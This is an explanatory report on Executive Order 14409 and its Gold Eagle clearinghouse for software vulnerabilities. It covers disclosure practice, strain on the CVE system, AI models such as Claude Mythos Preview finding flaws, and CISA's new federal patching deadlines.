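# Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

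## How software flaws were reported and fixed before June 2026, and what AI changed

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2, 2026. Section 2(d) instructed the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, a central point that receives reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to whoever must act. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14, 2026 under the name Gold Eagle.

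The United States already had a system for reporting and fixing software flaws, which was more than 25 years old and ran largely on voluntary cooperation. By the spring of 2026 it was in trouble, partly because AI models had become very good at finding flaws.

### From discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break into, damage or misuse a system. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

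Most researchers who find a vulnerability in widely used software follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They first tell those who can fix the flaw, in private, and tell the public once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Publishing the flaw at once would warn users, but it would also help attackers before anyone had a fix. For commercial software, the report goes to the vendor. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, it goes to the maintainers, who look after the project, often without pay. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual timing as 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. The 90-day deadline puts some pressure on slow vendors, and the 45 days give users time to install the fix. These terms are mostly custom, and the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research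 group at Georgia Tech, describes the arrangement as decentralized and based on accepted norms and standards.

When a vendor does not answer, or one flaw affects dozens of vendors, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its analysts find the affected companies and try to get them to publish together. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as a federally funded research organization, runs CERT/CC and VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC uses for this work.

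Along the way, the flaw receives an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, such as CVE-2021-44228, which contains the year and a serial number. The nonprofit MITRE runs the program, and CISA, a federal agency described below, pays for it. MITRE also authorizes other organizations, many of them software companies, to issue identifiers for flaws within their own scope. Without a shared identifier, a bank, its software supplier and its security tools could each use a different name for the same flaw, and the mismatch would be hard to notice.

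A CVE record can contain very little information, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, copies each record into its National Vulnerability Database and adds details. These include a severity score, the affected products, and links to advisories and patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first, and many scanning tools compare the lists of affected products with the software on a network.

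The vendor then releases the patch, but many users are slow to install it. Researchers at Anthropic call the interval between release and installation the "patch gap". *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can use the patch to find the bug, by comparing the old code with the new to see what the vendor repaired.

If attackers use the flaw, CISA can add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which it opened in November 2021. The catalog is much shorter than the CVE list because an entry requires evidence of a real attack. CISA created the catalog together with a Binding Operational Directive, which required civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. Companies didn't have to comply, but many used the catalog to decide which flaws to fix first.

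### Log4j

A flaw in Log4j went through all of these steps in 2021, but they were not enough. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of what a program does. A small group of volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained it. In late November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw to them. An attacker only had to get a certain line of text into a log, for instance by typing it into a chat box. Log4j would then treat the text as an instruction, fetch code from a server the attacker chose, and run it.

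Details became public on December 9, before most users had a fix, and attacks spread quickly. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Apache's first patch was incomplete, and the volunteers released several more that month.

Fixing Log4j was easier than fixing the thousands of other products that contained it, often several layers down, because one developer had built on another's component, which in turn relied on Log4j. Many organizations did not know they had it, and they often had to wait for each supplier to ship a separate update. Log4j's maintainers had no list of who used it. CISA compiled a public list of affected products and ordered civilian agencies to act. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer. The usual argument for national coordination of flaws in shared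 open-source code is that somebody has to reach the hospitals and power companies that have never heard of the component.

### The government bodies involved

Five federal bodies recur in the history of the order:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as banks, hospitals, power and water whose failure would harm the country.
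- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks, and also helps to protect the government's most sensitive systems. It looks for vulnerabilities for both purposes, which sometimes gives it a reason to keep one secret.
- The Department of War is the name that the Trump administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025. It runs the military's networks, and the NSA belongs to it.
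- The National Cyber Director advises the President from an office in the White House and coordinates cyber policy among the agencies. The office has a small staff and does not itself run networks or handle vulnerability reports.
- The Treasury is the lead agency for the security of the financial sector. Before June 2026 it had no general role in coordinating software fixes.

An executive order is a President's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct them to use powers and money that Congress has already granted, but it cannot appropriate new money or compel private companies to act unless a statute authorizes it. A later President can revoke it.

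### Models that find vulnerabilities

Programs that automatically search software for flaws have existed for decades. In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose language models, which can read code much as a programmer does, began to find serious flaws in large numbers and write exploits for them.

The clearest break came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's researchers were more worried about its ability to build exploits than its ability to find complex flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could turn vulnerabilities into exploit primitives, the building blocks of an attack, such as the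 ability to overwrite a piece of memory. It could then combine these primitives into a complete attack, which had usually required scarce human skill.

Anthropic held the model back from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organizations early access so they could find and patch their own flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

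The early finds were in software that experts had already examined closely. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and a flaw in the video encoder FFmpeg that 5 million automated tests had missed. There were also several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that could give an attacker complete control of a machine.

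On May 22, Anthropic reported that the project's partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla's result seems more solid than Cloudflare's, since developers had to accept each flaw as real to fix it.

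Anthropic also ran Mythos itself over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, then tried to reproduce a portion of the findings and judged their severity afresh. The counts as of May 22 were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Findings that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical findings that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
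| Checked findings that proved real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked findings that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical bugs that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical bugs with a patch | 75 |

A false-alarm rate under 10% is low for this kind of work, particularly at this volume. The model was less reliable about severity. More than a third of the findings it rated high or critical were either false or less serious than rated. Anthropic multiplied the 62.4% by the 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in the open-source code. The projection assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, and Anthropic did not explain how it chose which to check first. These numbers also don't show how many flaws the model missed.

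The patching figures at the bottom of the table mattered most for policy. Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious bugs in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic gave three reasons: much of the 90-day disclosure window remained, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports from other sources, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for bugs that Anthropic had not yet checked, and the company sent them 1,129.

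Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That total includes flaws of every severity, so it isn't directly comparable to the 75. Anthropic plausibly attributes the gap to the fact that a company can change its own code at will, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer and go through coordinated disclosure.

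The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) doubted Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he thought there was "something fishy about the data", given how few of the flaws had patches, and he objected that the company withheld the details and asked for trust. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The patch count is perhaps less odd than he suggested, since Anthropic's report came out 45 days after the project's launch. His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Coordinated disclosure does require silence about unpatched flaws, but outsiders then had to rely on Anthropic's totals. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it judged the model a step up over previous frontier models, in a field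 where performance was already improving rapidly. Those tests included simulated attacks with many steps, so they do not settle whether Mythos was better at the narrower job of finding flaws. Anthropic conceded that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, if not the most sophisticated ones.

### How fast attackers moved

Slow patching does the most harm when attackers are quick. The best-known measure of their speed comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report published in March 2026 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The report estimated the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at −7 days for 2025. Cybersecurity Dive later described this as patches lagging behind exploits by an average of seven days, which is correct but easy to misread.

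*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) describes how Mandiant's analysts measured time to exploit in an earlier study of 60 vulnerabilities. They took flaws with a known attack and counted the days from each patch's release to the first observed attack, using a negative number if the attack came before the patch. The time to exploit is the average of these counts. For example, if attackers used one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 5 days before and a third 14 days after, the average would be −7 days.

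The average leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked, so it does not mean that a typical vulnerability comes under attack a week before its patch. It depends heavily on the share of zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that zero-days made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2023. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* raises the possibility that the average falls because defenders get better at spotting zero-days, even if attackers have not changed. An error in the other direction is also likely, because the first attack often goes unnoticed or has only a vague date, which makes attackers look slower than they were.

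The measured time to exploitation also depends on the starting point. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* cites a measure that counts from public disclosure instead of the patch, and that fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. The two measures give different numbers of days, but both have fallen. Mandiant's own average went from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Better detection seems unlikely to account for the whole decline.

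AI was probably not the main cause either. The −7 figure is based on data from 2025, before Mythos was available to anyone outside Anthropic, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. In the cases Mandiant could see, attackers were already exploiting flaws before patches were released, when finding flaws and writing exploits still took considerable human skill.

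### The strain on the CVE system

The shared records were poorly prepared for a wave of new findings. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE program's board that federal funding was about to lapse and that operations would stop the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last minute, for 11 months. According to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026), the scare led a group of security veterans to set up a CVE Foundation to end the program's dependence on a single government. It also sped up the European Union's work on its own vulnerability database, which opened a month later and imports its data from CVE. Several experts feared that rival catalogs would again leave one flaw with many names.

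By March 2026 the worry had shifted from money to the volume of reports. At the RSAC security conference that month, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, said that maintainers there had received roughly 5,200 private vulnerability reports in the first 24 days of March, eight times the historical norm. It is hard to tell from that count how many reports described real flaws. Ficorilli also said that sorting out CVE data took five to eight times longer than it used to because the information had become so poor, which may be a more telling figure. She called the decline in quality "an existential crisis". Bob Lord, a member of the CVE board, traced part of the problem to the format, which lets people enter arbitrary text that breaks defenders' automated tools. Another board member, Katie Noble of Intel, complained that the program had taken more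 than three years to build a new website.

On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to analyze every CVE. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST analyzed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On the day of the announcement, the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

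Under the new rules, NIST gives priority to certain groups of flaws, including those in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one, and it moved its backlog of older unanalyzed records, which had been growing since early 2024, into a "not scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw.

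This was a reasonable way to ration a small staff, though NIST acknowledged that the criteria might miss some high-impact flaws. A flaw enters CISA's catalog only after someone has exploited it, and no attacker was known to have used most of the flaws that Mythos was finding. Unless those flaws fell into one of NIST's other priority groups, defenders would have to rely on whatever the submitter had written, at a time when the quality of submissions was falling. NIST's growth figures, like Mandiant's average, predate the release of Mythos, so the model did not cause the backlog.

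In its May 22 report, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos and said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. It called for a larger effort across the software industry to manage the findings. Eleven days later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic opened the project to about 150 more organizations. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day.

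## June 2, 2026: the order and its instruction to form a clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 takes up three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the instruction to form a clearinghouse is a single sentence. Most of the order assigns jobs to federal officials. Section 1 of the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the policy. It attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and commits the government to working with the private sector to harden computer systems, protect intellectual property from theft and develop AI-enabled capabilities. Section 1 assigns no tasks, but it helps to explain why the later sections put no obligations on companies.

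The order's 30-day deadlines fell on July 2, 2026, and its 60-day deadlines on August 1.

| Provision | Responsible official or body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: policy | None | None |
| Section 2(a): defend National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Section 2(b): defend the Department of War's systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
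| Section 2(c): issue directives for civilian federal systems and widen access to defensive tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Section 2(d): form the clearinghouse | Secretary of the Treasury | July 2 |
| Section 2(e): look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Section 2(f): expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
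| Section 3: set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access | Secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | August 1 |
| Section 4: give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime | Attorney General | None |
| Section 5: general provisions | None | None |

### How the order came about

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that banks had warned about the Federal Reserve systems they use to pay each other. One of these, Fedwire, carried more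 than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of those payments if it failed.

The administration's plans changed several times that spring. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible vetting system for AI models to the approval of new drugs, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a milder draft that would revamp existing cybersecurity information-sharing programs to include AI companies. By May 21 the draft called for a new body under the Treasury.

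A dispute inside the government may have contributed to the choice of the Treasury. Relying on anonymous officials, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that Bessent thought National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was responding too slowly to Mythos, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found the reason for the choice unclear and guessed that it reflected Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

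Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. Trump had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI czar, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks relayed industry fears that voluntary review of new models would become a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China. Senior aides, including Bessent, Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, then revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump approved it on the night of June 1, and aides finished the text the next morning.

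The dispute was almost entirely about Section 3. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced the shelved draft in full, and the draft's Section 2(d) is identical to the one Trump signed. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90, before its developer gave it to other partners.

Bessent gave a different account to the Senate Finance Committee on June 3. He said the only change was to shorten the clearinghouse deadline from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The leaked draft already gave him 30 days, so he or the reporter probably confused this deadline with that of another provision. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, replied that he had seen a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary". It must have been a different version,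 since collaboration with industry was voluntary in the leaked draft too.

### What Section 2(d) requires

Under Section 2(d), the Treasury Secretary "shall form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War through the head of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the head of CISA. The commas also allow a reading in which the three secretaries share the duty, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarized the provision as an instruction to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA together. Section 3 counts against that reading, because it gives the three secretaries a shared duty and lists them all before the officials to be consulted. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin also told a House committee that Treasury Secretary Bessent was leading.

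Bessent has to consult other officials, but he doesn't have to adopt their views. In mid-June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his clash with Cairncross, one of the officials he had to consult, had deepened and that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokesperson said that the two were working closely together.

The word "form" leaves Bessent free to make the clearinghouse a Treasury office, a contractor, a committee or an arrangement with an existing body. The "AI" in its name is also loose, because its tasks concern software vulnerabilities in general, whether people or AI find them.

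The clearinghouse's first task is to coordinate and deconflict scanning, which means arranging who scans which software so that teams do not repeat each other's work. By June there was a real chance of such repetition, because Anthropic's partners were searching code with Mythos and a second group was using a similar OpenAI model. Someone would have to keep a list of who was scanning what, and companies would have to disclose their plans. The list would be sensitive because it would show where unpatched flaws are likely to turn up. Some repetition is also useful, because one model may find a flaw that another missed.

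The provision does not define scanning. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the term might mean using AI tools to look for flaws in the systems of critical infrastructure operators. Testing a hospital's live network, unlike reading open-source code, would require the hospital's permission. The order leaves the federal law against unauthorized computer access in place, and Section 4 instructs the Attorney General to enforce that law more actively.

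The clearinghouse must also discover and validate vulnerabilities. To discover them, it needs a capable model, computing power and people who can direct the search, or AI companies willing to supply all three. Validation means checking that a reported flaw is real and that someone could exploit it, which takes a lot of skilled work. By late May, Anthropic's reviewers had checked fewer than a third of the most serious findings in open-source software.

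Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, told congressional staff at a June 12 briefing that Mythos supplies exploit code with each vulnerability (transcript, Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026). That should speed up validation, because a reviewer can run the exploit against a test copy of the software. But the clearinghouse could end up holding many working attacks on unpatched programs. Schwartz had also heard that about 15% of the findings were chains, in which several minor flaws together make a critical one. Reviewers who judged each flaw separately could dismiss them all as minor.

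The remaining task is to coordinate and prioritize remediation (the fixing of flaws) and the distribution of patches. The vendor or maintainer would still write the patch, and each user would still install it. Schwartz described an infrastructure company that asked its security supplier how many patches were in the latest download and was told 50, when two or three had been usual. The company said it could handle only three, because it had to test each one across its systems. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast, the cable and internet company, added that a patch in one place can take down something else.

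For a company in this position, the most useful service would be advice on which patches are urgent and which have caused problems elsewhere. Schwartz hoped for roughly that, partly because he considered the standard severity scores a poor guide, especially for vulnerabilities that are chained together. "Distribution" more likely means making sure that operators hear about a patch and can get it than having the clearinghouse supply it. Vendors already have channels for supplying patches, and a second source would give attackers something else to imitate.

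Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, hoped the clearinghouse would put most of its effort into repairing vulnerabilities. He expected plenty of information about them and thought the harder problem was getting institutions to act on it. The low patch counts Anthropic reported in May support this view.

### What the text leaves out

Section 2(d) provides no funding for the clearinghouse. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted that the order relied on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The search for grants under Section 2(e) would not solve this problem, because it covers applicants who develop ways to detect vulnerabilities, and by June the shortage was in the capacity to fix them.

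Companies have no duty to report a flaw, reveal their scanning plans or patch anything by a given date. Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent answered that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". Warner's worry is reasonable, since a vendor that ignores its bug reports today could ignore the clearinghouse too. But a tougher order could not have done much to prevent that without help from Congress.

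The order's most surprising omission is confidentiality protection for vulnerability reports. Section 3 lists protections for the AI models that developers show to the government, including rules on nondisclosure and insider risks. Section 2(d) has nothing similar for vulnerability reports, although a leaked report on an unpatched flaw could immediately help an attacker. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), a collection of comments by the think tank's staff, Ritika Verma praised the order for its emphasis on "strong protection, retention, and access controls". A clearinghouse would need such controls, but the order does not require them for this one. It also leaves open whether the NSA may use companies' reports to gather intelligence.

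The order also sets no target for the number of flaws fixed or the time taken to fix them, so Bessent could comply by forming a body that did very little. It does not require him to report to Congress, and it does not explain how the new body should work with CERT/CC or the CVE program, which were already doing parts of the same job.

### The order's legal force

The limits in Section 5 are standard in executive orders. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". Bessent therefore has to rely on what the Treasury already has, or on help from other agencies. Section 5 also preserves the legal authority of other departments, so CISA keeps its catalog and its power to issue directives, and Bessent can't command staff at CISA or the NSA.

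Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A bank could not sue under the order if the clearinghouse opened late, nor could a hospital if nobody warned it about a flaw. The order does not affect rights under other laws.

A later President could revoke the order with only a signature. Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, this way on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had signed it on October 30, 2023. The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in the old one. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Warner welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

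Revoking the order would remove the instruction to run a clearinghouse but would not necessarily close the clearinghouse, since a future Treasury Secretary could continue it under the department's ordinary powers. A lack of money or interest could end it just as easily. Only a statute could make it more secure, by giving it its own budget and duties that a President could not cancel.

### First reactions to the clearinghouse

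Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House described the clearinghouse's purpose as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities "at scale".

Schwartz reported that critical infrastructure companies were even keener than technology companies. To explain why, he cited figures from an unnamed company in his group. Two years earlier, it had dealt with 50 known exploits for new flaws across all its software, and Mythos was now finding 40 flaws a day. He called this a 300-fold increase. The figures don't support that number, because flaws that a company finds in its own code are normally far more common than flaws with a known exploit. Still, the patching load had clearly grown a great deal.

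But people meant different things by a clearinghouse. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC is a group through which companies in one sector, such as finance, warn each other about threats. FedScoop reported that Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs, thought the clearinghouse "mirrors" this proposal and that the two together pointed to a lasting system. At the June 12 briefing, Kate Charlet of Google described separate jobs for them. She saw a need to handle vulnerabilities that did not suit the usual disclosure process, and thought an ISAC could share information more broadly.

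Schwartz was less sure. He said both proposals were so general that "people are seeing what they want to see", and he could imagine versions that clashed and versions that were identical. His seems the fairest reading of the text. He also said the industry was uneasy about a government-run AI-ISAC, because companies had set up almost all the successful ISACs themselves. The clearinghouse was also a government creation, and it would depend just as much on companies being willing to take part. All four panelists wanted Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information.

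Opinions at the Institute for Security and Technology were divided. Verma thought that a trusted place to gather reports on undisclosed flaws could become an early-warning system for whole industries. Nicholas Leiserson agreed that the flood of new flaws and worthless AI-written reports called for government action. But like several other critics, he doubted that the Treasury should lead, and he objected that the CVE program still needed modernizing. Fatima Faisal Khan criticized the lack of a way to exchange information with allies. That gap matters because American and foreign companies use much of the same software, and its maintainers may live anywhere. Section 2(d) does not prevent Bessent from arranging such exchanges, though.

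The Internet Governance Project rejected the clearinghouse on June 18, calling it "distinctly misplaced". Its main evidence was Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal system through which agencies and companies exchange technical signs of attacks. Participation had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants in 2024, and one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Many users ignored the government's feeds because the entries lacked the context needed to act on them safely. The group preferred that AI companies give their models directly to the people who run and maintain software, as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing.

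This record is a good reason to doubt that companies will use a federal service merely because it exists, but it is weaker evidence about the clearinghouse's particular job. A defender can act alone on signs of an attack, while news of a flaw in a shared component has to reach the one person who can fix it and then everyone who uses the component. Glasswing worked well for companies that owned their code, and much less well for open-source projects with overloaded volunteers. The group also described the clearinghouse as part of a system of federal gatekeeping, but Section 2(d) contains no approval step, and the complaint fits the early access scheme in Section 3 better.

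The Congressional Research Service published its analysis on July 9, a week after the deadline for forming the clearinghouse. It concluded that the plan could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure if operators received timely information they could act on. It also warned that concentrating sensitive data about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers. The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14.

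## June and July 2026: the directives on federal systems, grants, hiring and prosecution

Section 2(c) produced a visible result before the clearinghouse did. On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA gave civilian agencies new deadlines for fixing software flaws, some as short as three days. The rest of Section 2 gives looser instructions to military, budget and personnel officials, and Section 4 covers criminal prosecution.

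### National security and military systems

Sections 2(a) and 2(b) deal with computers that CISA's directives mostly do not apply to. Section 2(a) covers National Security Systems, as defined by a federal statute. The statute includes systems that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, and systems that hold classified information. It also includes other systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, but leaves out routine office work such as payroll. Because the definition depends on what a system does, the State Department can own one just as the military can.

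The order gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that writes the security rules for these systems, until July 2 to "prioritize" their defense. Section 2(b) gave the Secretary of War the same task and deadline for "Department of War information systems". The order does not define that phrase, but its ordinary meaning would include the department's email and payroll systems as well as its command networks. Both directives therefore cover a system that controls missiles, but only 2(b) covers the payroll system.

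Both provisions call for "appropriate and expeditious action" without specifying the action, and neither requires the official to report publicly on it. An outsider would struggle to judge whether either official complied, even with full access to the facts.

On June 5 Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on the use of AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum supports the order's objectives by having defense, energy and intelligence officials work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technology. This could include joint testing and technical support. It seems closer to the order's policy of protecting American technology from theft than to the defense of military networks.

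### CISA's new patching deadlines

CISA responded to Section 2(c) with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which appears to be the only such directive it issued between the signing of the order and early December.

The new directive replaced two older ones. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity flaws on systems connected to the internet. The second, from 2021, established the catalog of known exploited flaws and normally allowed two weeks to fix a newly discovered one, though CISA often allowed three.

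CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE identifier. The agency has to answer the first itself, because only the agency knows where it has installed the software. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to this table:

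| Reachable from outside? | Attack can be automated? | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalog | Deadline if in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
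| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

A flaw with at least three of the four risk factors gets the three-day deadline. The most important cell is probably the bottom one in the fourth column, which gives agencies three days to fix certain flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Most of the flaws Mythos found are also not known to have been exploited. The 2021 directive did not cover such flaws. The rule still depends on someone assigning the flaw a CVE identifier and on CISA judging the flaw correctly.

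The directive also lets agencies postpone many fixes. Chris Butera, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that only about 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities would need a fix within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Waiting is sensible when staff are short, provided the 60% really are low-risk. But attackers who have already entered a network often use internal flaws to move around it, and the table gives those flaws the longest deadlines.

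The directive includes the check for intruders because patching a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it. *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, summarizes CISA's recommended schedule. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalog, the agency should determine whether it needs the check. By the end of the first day, it should copy the contents of memory, which are lost when a computer loses power, and apply the patch. It should spend the second day looking for signs of unauthorized access and finish a report by the end of the third.

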